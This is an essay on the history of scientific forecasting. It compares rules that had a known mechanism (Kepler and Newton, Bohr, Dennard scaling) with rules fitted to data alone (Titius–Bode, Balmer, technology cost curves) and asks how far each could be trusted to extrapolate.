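Kepler forecast that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and died a year before the event. Pierre Gassendi watched it in Paris by projecting the Sun's image onto a screen. Smith (2014), in *Pierre Gassendi and the Transit of Mercury*, gives the error in Kepler's longitude as 13 arcminutes, against more than 1° for Philip van Lansbergen's tables and more than 4° for those of Longomontanus, Tycho's former assistant. Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631* puts the planet's arrival nearly five hours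 before the time Kepler predicted. Mercury crosses the Sun at roughly 6 arcminutes an hour, so that would be an error of almost half a degree. The two figures for Kepler's error disagree, but his forecast was the most accurate of the three by either one.

Comparisons over many dates are better evidence for a set of tables than a single date, because even poor tables are sometimes right. In Tycho's notebooks, as tabulated in the journal Inference, the Copernican tables were wrong about Mercury's position by 1°50′ on 25 October 1586 but by only 5′ on 11 November. Kollerstrom (2004), in *William Crabtree's Venus transit observation*, reports that errors for Mercury in the older tables could reach ten degrees, and that Owen Gingerich's recomputations found Kepler's tables about ten times better for the planets generally. Even so, for the 1639 transit of Venus, Kepler's tables were half a degree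 out in longitude and nine hours early.

### The third law from gravity

Newton's theory gives the third law in a few lines for a circular orbit. Let the Sun have mass S and the planet mass P, a distance a apart. Each attracts the other with a force GSP/a², where G is a constant. Both circle their common centre of mass, and the planet's distance from that point is aS/(S + P). To keep the planet on a circle of this size with period T, the force must equal P × aS/(S + P) × (2π/T)². Equating the two forces and rearranging,

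a³/T² = G(S + P)/4π²

Kepler's constant therefore depends slightly on the planet. Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass, so its a³/T² is 0.1% larger than that of a planet with negligible mass. For the Earth, the excess is 0.0003%. Kepler had no chance of noticing. A change of 0.1% in a³ is a change of only 0.03% in a, and Tufts University puts the error in his mean distance for Jupiter at 0.05%. (Niels Bohr later made the same kind of correction for the hydrogen atom.)

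The formula also implies that the law should hold only for bodies that orbit the same central mass and are much less massive than it. Density isn't in the formula, so the seventh planet that would have troubled Kepler poses no problem. Jupiter's moons should follow the same law with a different constant, and Newton could use that constant to estimate Jupiter's mass relative to the Sun's.

Kepler's second law, that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, follows from any force that always points toward the Sun, whatever its strength. His first law, that the orbit is a closed ellipse with the Sun at one focus, also requires the force to weaken with the square of the distance. This gave astronomers a reason to prefer the ellipse, which observation had not done. Smeenk notes in *Cosmology and Physical Astronomy in Newton's General Scholium* that seventeenth-century measurements were not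 accurate enough to exclude other ovals, despite the success of Kepler's tables. Gallavotti (2008) stresses in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* that all three laws are exact only when the other planets' pulls are negligible. Newton's theory could calculate those pulls, which Kepler's laws leave out.

### The drift of Jupiter and Saturn

Kepler knew that his laws were incomplete. In a letter of 1625 he wrote that Jupiter, Saturn and Mars showed an irregularity that would take centuries of observation to analyse. Later the English astronomer Edmond Halley compared ancient and modern positions and concluded that Jupiter was speeding up and Saturn slowing down. His tables included a steady change in each planet's rate, which over 2,000 years put Jupiter 3°49′ ahead and Saturn 9°16′ behind. This correction was a phenomenological law added to Kepler's. Extrapolated far enough,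 it implied that Jupiter would move toward the Sun and Saturn would leave the solar system.

Having the right mechanism did not produce an answer quickly. Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange both calculated the planets' effects on each other from Newton's theory and got results that disagreed with each other and with observation. Pierre-Simon Laplace found the cause in 1785. Jupiter takes 11.862 years to go round the Sun and Saturn 29.457, so five of Jupiter's circuits (59.3 years) last almost as long as two of Saturn's (58.9). The planets therefore keep passing each other near the same three places, and small pulls that would otherwise average out accumulate for centuries. The three places move slowly round the orbits, and eventually the effect reverses. A full cycle lasts

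1/(5/29.457 − 2/11.862) ≈ 880 years

and at its extremes, Jupiter is about a third of a degree from where it would otherwise be and Saturn about four fifths of a degree. Astronomers call this the long inequality.

Laplace also showed that the two drifts must keep a fixed ratio, which depends on the planets' masses and the sizes of their orbits. If Saturn had fallen 9°16′ behind, Jupiter should have gained 3°58′, close to Halley's 3°49′. This was a hindcast, a forecast of data that were already known but not used to make it. Because the drifts were cyclical in Laplace's theory, Halley's steady trend had to reverse. Johann Heinrich Lambert had already noticed such a reversal in 1773, which Halley's rule could not accommodate. In observations since the mid-seventeenth century, Saturn was speeding up and Jupiter slowing down.

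### A comet and a planet

From Kepler on, astronomers commonly assumed that comets moved in straight lines. Newton treated them as subject to the same force as the planets, and in 1705 Halley used the theory to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet on a long elliptical orbit. He expected it to return around the end of 1758.

The previous two orbits of Halley's comet had lasted about 76.1 and 74.9 years. Adding those intervals to the 1682 date would have given a return between August 1757 and November 1758. Alexis Clairaut, with Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, instead calculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet over some 150 years, step by step and by hand. They found that Jupiter would make the new orbit 518 days longer than the last, and Saturn would add another 100. In November 1758 Clairaut announced that the comet would pass closest to the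 Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March, four months after the latest date suggested by the earlier intervals. The new orbit was 586 days longer than the last, compared with the predicted 618.

Astronomers used Newton's theory to infer Neptune's position from its effect on Uranus. By the 1840s Uranus was about 2 arcminutes from its computed position, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was also pulling on Uranus and calculated where it had to be. Johann Galle looked for it in Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found it that night, within a degree of the predicted position.

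| Neptune | Le Verrier's forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Longitude from the Sun, 1 January 1847 | 326°32′ | 327°24′ |
| Mean distance (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Period | 217 years | 165 years |
| Eccentricity | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position well but its orbit poorly. He took his starting value for the distance from the Titius–Bode rule, under which the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, follow 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. The rule had no known mechanism but had worked tolerably well out to Uranus. It gave 38.8 for the next planet, which was much too far. A larger mass and an elongated orbit in Le Verrier's solution compensated for most of the error, because they produced nearly the same pull on Uranus during the decades when astronomers had observed it. Those observations constrained the new planet's direction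 far better than its distance, much as Ptolemy's had done for the planets he knew. A forecast from a well-tested mechanism can therefore still have the weakness of a phenomenological rule if the forecaster uses one to fill in a missing value.

### Vulcan and the limit of Newton's theory

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves round the Sun by about 574 arcseconds a century relative to the stars. The pulls of the other planets account for 531 of these. Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds, and Simon Newcomb later corrected it to 43.

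Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then said he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier calculated an orbit from the sighting, with a period of just under 20 days, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. He forecast a possible transit for 22 March 1877, but observers saw nothing. Astronomers also searched the sky close to the Sun during eclipses. Two reported new objects in 1878, but nobody confirmed them, and photographs from eclipses in the early 1900s showed no body large enough to explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

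Another option was to adjust the law itself. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's predicted motion would match observations if gravity weakened with the power 2.00000016 of the distance instead of 2. This was curve fitting, with one free number and one anomaly. Hall's exponent adds the same small rotation on every circuit of any orbit, and the Moon makes more than 1,300 circuits a century, so its orbit would turn by roughly an extra 140 arcseconds in that time. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out in 1903.

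Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in November 1915, gives an extra rotation per circuit of

6πGS/[c²a(1 − e²)] radians

where S is again the Sun's mass and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury makes 415 circuits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, and Einstein had no free number to adjust. For the Earth, which is farther out and makes fewer circuits, the same formula gives less than 4.

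The formula also indicates how far Newton's theory can be trusted. The correction depends on GS/(c²a), which is about 2.5 parts in 100 million at Mercury's distance and smaller for every planet beyond it. That explains why astronomers could use the theory to find Neptune but not to account for Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory does not include the speed of light, so Le Verrier could not have calculated this limit in 1859. He had two planets that strayed from their computed orbits, and an extra mass would have removed either discrepancy on paper. Newton's theory had shown when Kepler's laws fail, such as when a planet is heavy or has a close neighbour. But the error that led to Vulcan was in the law of force itself, which Newton had inferred from the observed motions without assigning it a cause.

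## Laws that extrapolated without a known mechanism

The Titius–Bode rule, which Le Verrier used for his starting estimate of Neptune's distance, still has no accepted theory behind it. In 1885 Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, also without a known mechanism. Both rules matched observations that their creators had not known about. Physicists still use Balmer's formula, but the Titius–Bode rule overestimated Neptune's distance from the Sun by 29%.

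### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Daniel Titius stated the rule in 1766, and Johann Elert Bode made it widely known a few years later. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance), where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. The rule uses 0.4 alone for Mercury, because n = −1 would give 0.55, which is much too far out.

| Body | n | Rule | Actual |
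|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Titius and Bode knew of six planets, none of which fit n = 3. William Herschel later discovered Uranus within about 2% of the distance for n = 6. After that, astronomers took the gap at n = 3 more seriously, and in 1800 a group of them organised a search. Giuseppe Piazzi, who was compiling a star catalogue, found Ceres in the gap on 1 January 1801.

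Ceres was a doubtful success for the Titius-Bode law, since it is one of many asteroids, and the whole belt has far less mass than any planet. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, tested how impressive the law's fit to the planets is. They generated imaginary systems of nine planets at random distances, discarded those with planets too close together to be stable, and fitted a rule of the form a + b·cⁿ to the rest. When they used strict definitions of "too close", the random systems fitted about as well as the real one.

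A planet keeps others out of a zone whose width grows with its distance from the Sun. If the zone extends a fraction V of that distance on each side, tightly packed planets have distances in the ratio (1 + V)/(1 − V), so V = 1/3 gives a doubling at each step. The real solar system fit the Titius–Bode rule much better than random systems did only when the rule could skip a gap and ignore three planets, exceptions that astronomers had chosen to suit the real system. The statistician Bradley Efron said in 1971 that fitting three parameters to ten points with three exceptions "brings one to the far edge of the known world".

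Planets around other stars provide a new test. Bovaird and Lineweaver fitted a looser rule, in which each system has its own constant ratio between successive orbital periods, and predicted unseen planets where adding them improved the fit. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched Kepler space telescope data for 97 of the predicted planets and found five. They estimated that about 33 of the 97 should pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth, though some would be too small to detect. They also found one planet that the rule had not predicted, and the rule no longer fit that system well once this planet was included.

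Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, then made 228 new predictions and shortlisted 77, expecting observers to detect about 15% of those. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) still rates this kind of spacing as the best description with only two free parameters. Even if that is right, a good fit to known planets is weak evidence that the rule can predict new ones.

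### Balmer's formula

Hot hydrogen gives off visible light only at a few sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of them precisely, and Balmer found that all four fitted

λ = B·k²/(k² − 4)

where λ is the wavelength, k is 3, 4, 5 or 6, and B is 3645.6 ångströms (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The largest discrepancy was about 1 part in 40,000.

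The formula predicted a fifth line at 3969.65, but Balmer knew of no such line. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured it and several more in the ultraviolet. The table compares the formula with Ångström's measurements for the first four lines and Vogel's for the others.

| k | Formula | Measured by 1885 | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
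| 3 | 6562.1 | 6562.1 | 6562.8 |
| 4 | 4860.8 | 4860.7 | 4861.3 |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | 4340.5 |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | 4101.7 |
| 7 | 3969.7 | 3969 | 3970.1 |
| 8 | 3888.6 | 3887 | 3889.1 |
| 9 | 3835.0 | 3834 | 3835.4 |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | 3797.9 |
| 11 | 3770.2 | 3769 | 3770.6 |

Vogel's measured wavelengths were all slightly lower than those Balmer calculated, but Balmer's formula was more accurate than the measurements. The formula's values are too low by about 1 part in 9,000 on every line, which means that the constant B was slightly wrong and the form of the equation was right.

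Balmer was less successful when he tried to generalise. He suggested replacing the 4 with n² to get further series of lines, and kept B the same. For n = 3 this puts the first line at 8,333 ångströms, but Friedrich Paschen found it in 1908 at about 18,750. The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg had published a better generalisation around 1890:

1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/k²)

With R = 4/B, this formula is identical to Balmer's for n = 2, and for n = 3 it gives 18,750. No one could have distinguished the two versions using the hydrogen lines known in 1885.

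Rydberg's full formula also covered other elements. Heinrich Kayser and Carl Runge proposed a competing formula for them, 1/λ = a + b/k² + c/k⁴, which had some success. According to *La scala dell'energia* (2016), Bohr's theory showed that Rydberg's formula was the right one.

### What Bohr's theory added

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, pictured hydrogen as one electron circling a nucleus. He assumed that only certain orbits are possible, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the atom gives off no light while the electron stays in one of them. Removing the electron from orbit n takes an energy of 2π²me⁴/(n²h²), where m and e are the electron's mass and charge and h is Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. When the electron drops from orbit k to orbit n, the atom emits the difference as light of frequency

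ν = (2π²me⁴/h³)(1/n² − 1/k²)

This is Rydberg's formula, but with the constant computed from quantities that physicists had measured in other experiments. Bohr calculated the constant as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, compared with an observed 3.290 × 10¹⁵. The 6% gap was within the uncertainty of his inputs, since a 1% error in h alone changes the result by 3%.

The constant computed from Bohr's theory was much worse than the fitted one for forecasting hydrogen's wavelengths, and would have put the red line at about 6,960 ångströms instead of 6,562. The theory was more useful for working out under what conditions the lines should appear. Physicists had seen only 12 lines of Balmer's series in vacuum tubes, while astronomers had recorded 33 in stars. In Bohr's model, the width of the atom grows as n², so an atom with its electron in orbit 33 is as wide as the average distance between molecules in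 a gas at about 1/38,000 of atmospheric pressure. Such atoms need a very thin gas, which gives enough light to observe only if there is an enormous amount of it. Radio astronomers later detected interstellar hydrogen with electrons in orbits as high as 350 (Kragh 2013, *The many faces of the Bohr atom*).

Helium was a harder test. In 1896 Williamina Fleming, at the Harvard College Observatory, measured an unfamiliar series of lines in the star ζ Puppis. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, noticed that Balmer's formula gave them if k could also take half values such as 4.5 and 5.5, and therefore attributed them to hydrogen. His formula was nearly exact, but he had the wrong element. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so in Bohr's theory a helium atom with only one electron left has a constant four times as large. Since

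4R(1/4² − 1/k²) = R[1/2² − 1/(k/2)²]

hydrogen with half values gives the same lines as helium with whole ones.

The British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler had produced the lines in a mixture of hydrogen and helium. He could not get them from pure hydrogen but still believed hydrogen was the source, according to *Early Atomic Models* (2012). The philosopher Imre Lakatos later called Bohr's reassignment of the lines to helium a "monster-adjustment", a label that *The isotope effect* (2011) repeats. Reinterpreting an awkward case this way can protect a bad theory, but Evan Evans, in Manchester, provided an independent check by finding the lines in pure helium.

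Fowler then objected that the measured ratio of the two constants was 4.0016, not 4. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, but it and the electron both circle their common centre of mass, as the Sun and a planet do in Newton's version of Kepler's third law. The correction replaces the electron's mass m with the reduced mass mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The ratio becomes 4.00163, with nothing adjusted to fit, and Fowler accepted the explanation. Pickering's wavelengths from 1897 were not accurate enough to settle the dispute. McEachern and Friedrich (2024), in *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*, calculate that they would have given 4.0010 or 4.0001, depending on which of his two sets of figures is used.

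Fowler also used the correction to calculate that a hydrogen nucleus weighs 1,836 times as much as an electron, give or take 12. The same correction implies that a heavier form of hydrogen should have slightly shifted spectral lines, a prediction that Kragh says directly guided the discovery of deuterium in 1932. By then physicists had given up Bohr's orbits, which never accounted properly for ordinary helium with its two electrons. The quantum mechanics that replaced them gives the same formula for hydrogen.

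### Telling the rules apart in advance

Before Pickering extended Balmer's formula, he fitted a different one, λ = 4650·k²/(k² − 4) − 1032, to six lines in the spectrum of ζ Puppis. It matched all six to within 5 ångströms, but he dropped it within a year. The formula gives 5,168 ångströms for the next line in the series, which is actually at 5,411.

| Rule | Fitted constants | Data points | Worst misfit | Error on new cases |
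|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titius–Bode | 3, plus a gap and an exception for Mercury | 6 | 5% | Ceres 1%, Uranus 2%, Neptune 29% |
| Pickering, 1896 | 2 | 6 | 0.13% | 4.5% on the next line |
| Balmer | 1 | 4 | 0.0025% | under 0.07% on five lines |

How closely a law fits the data is informative mainly when compared with the measurement error. Astronomers in Titius's time knew the relative distances of the planets to much better than 1%, so his rule's misses of about 5% for Mars and Saturn were too large to be measurement errors. The differences between Balmer's formula and Ångström's measurements were small enough to be errors in the measurements.

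Balmer also had the best ratio of data to constants, but the ratio somewhat overstates his case because it leaves out the arrangements of whole numbers he tried before he found one that worked.

Success on new cases would have been least helpful as a test in 1801, when the Titius–Bode law had fit every new case. Only one of its successes, Uranus, was an extrapolation. Ceres lay inside the fitted range, and any rule with roughly constant ratios between distances would have found it, because the geometric mean of the distances of Mars and Jupiter is also 2.8 astronomical units. Balmer had five new lines to check, and his extrapolation was safer. His lines converge on a limit at 3645.6 ångströms, so an error in the formula had little room to grow, whereas Titius–Bode nearly doubles the distance at every step.

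Another clue was that hydrogen gives the same spectral lines in a tube in Uppsala as in a star, whereas the planets' distances are a single case of what Mill called collocation, an arrangement that might have been otherwise. A careful astronomer in 1801 could probably have judged the Titius–Bode law doubtful on these grounds, but could not have known that it would fail for the next planet discovered.

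### Hindcasts of technology costs

Technology costs provide a larger sample than a few famous rules for judging how often unexplained trends continue. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six proposed laws using annual costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost is a power law of cumulative production, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage.

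The researchers ran hindcasts for each technology from many starting years, fitting each law only to the earlier data. Wright's law forecast most accurately, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. A law by the economist William Nordhaus that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers left it out of the final ranking.

The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose steadily by about 2.5 percentage points for each year of the forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

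Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and cost halves every six, then cost falls by 29% with each doubling of production, and it is impossible to tell from the record whether time or experience is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. If a government suddenly doubled production, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in costs while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate, but the database had too few such breaks to test this.

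Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year brings an average change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the expected squared error after τ years is proportional to

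τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from a wrong estimate of the trend. In most tests they used m = 5, for which the sum is 1.2 after one year, 10 after five and 100 after twenty. A typical error is then about nine times as large after twenty years as after one.

The real errors grew in this way but were larger, with squared errors about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that each shock partly carries over into the next year. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence, but a single value worked at nearly all horizons. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to check this.

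For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, their method gives a central forecast of about 15 cents in 2030. The 95% range runs from roughly 2 cents to $1.13, and there is a 5% chance that the price would not have fallen at all. So even 33 years of data support only a loose forecast 17 years ahead.

### The trends that nobody remembers

People still know Balmer's formula and Moore's law because they kept working, while few have heard of Pickering's formula of 1896. Judging trends by the famous ones therefore makes trends seem more reliable than they are.

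Large databases reduce this problem but don't remove it. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of data, which excludes any product abandoned sooner. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. They wanted to study technologies that improve, but they selected them using each complete record, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. They also found that removing half of the technologies at random hardly changed how errors grew, so the result doesn't depend on a few technologies in the database. However, this test can't measure the effect of leaving out technologies that were never in the database.

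Lists of forecasts published in advance avoid the problem because the failures stay on the list. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed the technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs and judged the forecasts poor. The magazine chose promising new technologies rather than extending measured trends, so its record doesn't show how often forecasts from cost curves fail.

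## Dennard scaling and the limit that device physics foresaw

For about thirty years, each generation of computer chips had smaller, faster and more energy-efficient transistors than the one before. Engineers knew why transistors were improving, whereas nobody had derived the falling technology costs in the hindcasts above from an underlying process. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM derived the pattern from device physics in 1974. They also noted that one part of the transistor's behaviour would not follow the pattern, and this exception ended it in the mid-2000s.

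### The 1974 rules

Nearly all digital chips use a type of switch called the MOSFET. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a channel in the silicon. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel with a thin insulating layer in between. When the gate's voltage rises above a threshold, electrons gather in the channel and the switch turns on.

Shortening only the channel makes the transistor a poor switch, because the drain begins to influence the current that the gate is meant to control. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, avoided this by dividing every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor k. They also multiplied by k the concentration of the impurity atoms that control how silicon conducts. An electric field is a voltage divided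 by a distance, so the fields stay the same, and the electrons travel shorter distances at the same speeds.

Capacitance, the charge needed per unit change in voltage, is proportional to area divided by thickness, so it scales by (1/k²)/(1/k) = 1/k. Current also scales by 1/k. A circuit's delay is the charge it must move divided by the current, and its power is voltage times current.

| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
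|---|---|---|
| Lengths, voltages, currents, capacitances | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay (voltage × capacitance / current) | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Area of a circuit | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power of a circuit (voltage × current) | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation of chips shrinks the dimensions of transistors by a factor of roughly 1.4. Under Dennard scaling, the same area then holds twice as many circuits, each can run 40% faster, and the chip gives off no more heat than before.

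Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with k = 5. They made transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) and measured the current at a range of voltages. The two sets of curves nearly coincided once the researchers shrank the scales for the smaller device by a factor of five. Electrons moved about 10% less easily in the smaller device because of the extra impurities, a minor departure from the rules.

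They also derived some exceptions. A thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross a scaled-down wire as it did before, even though the transistors at each end are faster. The most important exception was the current that flows when a transistor is off.

### One derived rule and two observed trends

Dennard's rules describe what happens if someone makes a transistor k times smaller, but not how soon anyone will do so. The schedule came from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. Nobody derived that from the physics of transistors. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, also followed an observed trend, rising faster than Dennard scaling could explain.

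Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, found that the clock speeds of Intel's processors had doubled with each generation, while scaling theory predicted an increase of 43%. Designers had supplied most of the rest by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer logic gates in each clock cycle. This method had a limit, because in practice a processor core needs a cycle of at least 14 to 16 standard gate delays, according to Kahng (2002) in *ITRS-2001 Overview*. About half of the growth in clock speed therefore came from a source that was running out for reasons unrelated to transistor size, which a line fitted to clock speeds would not have shown.

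The industry did not follow Dennard's rule for voltages either. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that processors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, largely so that new chips would work with existing systems. Voltages then fell roughly in proportion to feature size. Power density still rose 30-fold, mainly because of faster clocks and other design changes that improved performance.

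### What does not shrink

A transistor below its threshold voltage is never completely off, because a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier between the source and the drain. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, by a factor of e for each increase equal to the thermal voltage. The thermal voltage depends only on temperature and is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Multiplying it by the natural logarithm of 10 gives about 60 millivolts, so leakage at room temperature falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts added to the threshold voltage.

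Real transistors do somewhat worse. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, gives about 80 millivolts per factor of ten, and Borkar assumes 100 for a chip at 100 °C. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts therefore multiplies the leakage by

- 10^(100/60) ≈ 46 for an ideal transistor at room temperature
- 10^(100/80) ≈ 18 for a typical one
- 10^(100/100) = 10 for a typical one at 100 °C, which leaks more to begin with.

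The effect is negligible while thresholds are high. If the current falls tenfold for every 80 millivolts below the threshold, a transistor with a threshold of 0.4 volts leaks about 1/100,000 of the current that flows at the threshold. At 0.2 volts, it leaks about 1/300. Taur calculated that each transistor on a chip with 100 million could leak no more than a few hundredths of a microampere on average, which puts the lowest usable threshold at about 0.2 volts. A transistor is slow unless the supply voltage is several times its threshold, so Taur put the minimum supply at about 1 volt.

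Once the voltage stops falling, shrinking a circuit no longer reduces its power. The power needed to switch a circuit is CV²f, where C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. With V fixed and a scaling factor k of 1.4, C falls to 0.71 and f rises to 1.4 times their previous values, so the circuit uses the same power in half the area, and power density doubles with every generation.

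The insulator under the gate also limits scaling. It must get thinner as the channel gets shorter, and Taur puts the thickness for a 100-nanometre channel at about 3 nanometres of silicon dioxide, which is a few layers of atoms. Electrons can pass through a layer this thin by quantum tunnelling, and the current grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner. If a chip can tolerate about 1 ampere of tunnelling current in total, the insulator can be no thinner than 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres.

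This limit applies to silicon dioxide. The gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's permittivity (how strongly it responds to an electric field) divided by its thickness. An insulator with a higher permittivity, called a high-κ insulator, can therefore be thicker and give the same control. Sery, Borkar and De, in *Life Is CMOS* (2002), reported that hafnium and zirconium dioxide leaked 100 to 1,000 times less than a silicon dioxide layer that gave the same control. Engineers knew from physics which property to look for, but they still had to find a material that worked in a factory.

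### The warnings

When Dennard and colleagues set out the scaling rules in 1974, they also gave the first warning, that designers "must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They considered lowering the chip's temperature by the factor k too, but that would have let electrons move more easily and upset the other rules. They were mainly concerned with memory chips, which store data as small charges that leak away. The scaling work had grown out of IBM's search for cheap memory in 1970, as Critchlow (1999) recalls in *MOSFET Scaling*.

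In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) set out scaling guidelines for the next ten years and explained why the threshold voltage could not keep shrinking with everything else. They expected leakage and tunnelling to remain manageable until about 2004.

Borkar's 1999 article extrapolated the trends of the time. If clocks kept doubling and chips kept growing, the 2010 successor to a 100-watt processor from 1999 would use 2,000 watts, even with falling voltages. Leakage per unit of transistor width would grow fivefold with each generation. Borkar noted that some chips had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate, and thought designers would have to limit chip size.

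The semiconductor industry also published a shared 15-year plan, to which more than 800 people contributed. In the 1999 edition, they warned that a "Red Brick Wall" could block further scaling by 2005. The wall was named after the red cells in the plan's tables, which marked requirements that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing. In the next edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001), they wrote that the industry could reach it as early as 2003.

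Yet the same edition contained projections that ran straight through the wall. These are the figures for high-performance processors, as Kahng presented them in June 2002:

| Year | Clock (GHz) | Supply (V) | Threshold (V) | Leakage (µA per µm of width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 3 |
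| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 10 |

A threshold voltage of 3 millivolts is about a ninth of the thermal voltage. If current falls tenfold for every 80-millivolt drop in gate voltage, a transistor with that threshold would still pass more than 90% of its threshold current when switched off.

The contributors worked backward to these numbers. They extrapolated the historical improvement in transistor speed, about 17% a year, took that rate as the goal, and used physics to calculate what would be necessary to sustain it. ITRS cautioned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number in the tables as sure to come true, and Kahng listed "requirement" against "prediction" among the project's tensions. Scoring the table as a forecast is therefore a little unfair, though it was the industry's agreed guide for planning research.

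Outsiders could check whether the numbers were consistent. In *Future Performance Challenges in Nanometer Design* (2001), Sylvester and Kaul checked the previous year's version of the plan using standard transistor equations. The plan allowed leakage to grow 23-fold between the 180- and 35-nanometre generations (manufacturers name generations after a feature size), but according to the equations, reaching the required currents would increase it 152-fold. They also found no published transistor running below 1 volt that came close to the targets.

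### What happened

Supply voltages stopped falling at about the level Taur had calculated. In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues reported that voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation, and that clock speeds had stopped growing rapidly. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) placed the turning point at the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. By then, leakage was a significant part of a chip's power, and lowering the supply and threshold voltages again would have increased total power for the same performance.

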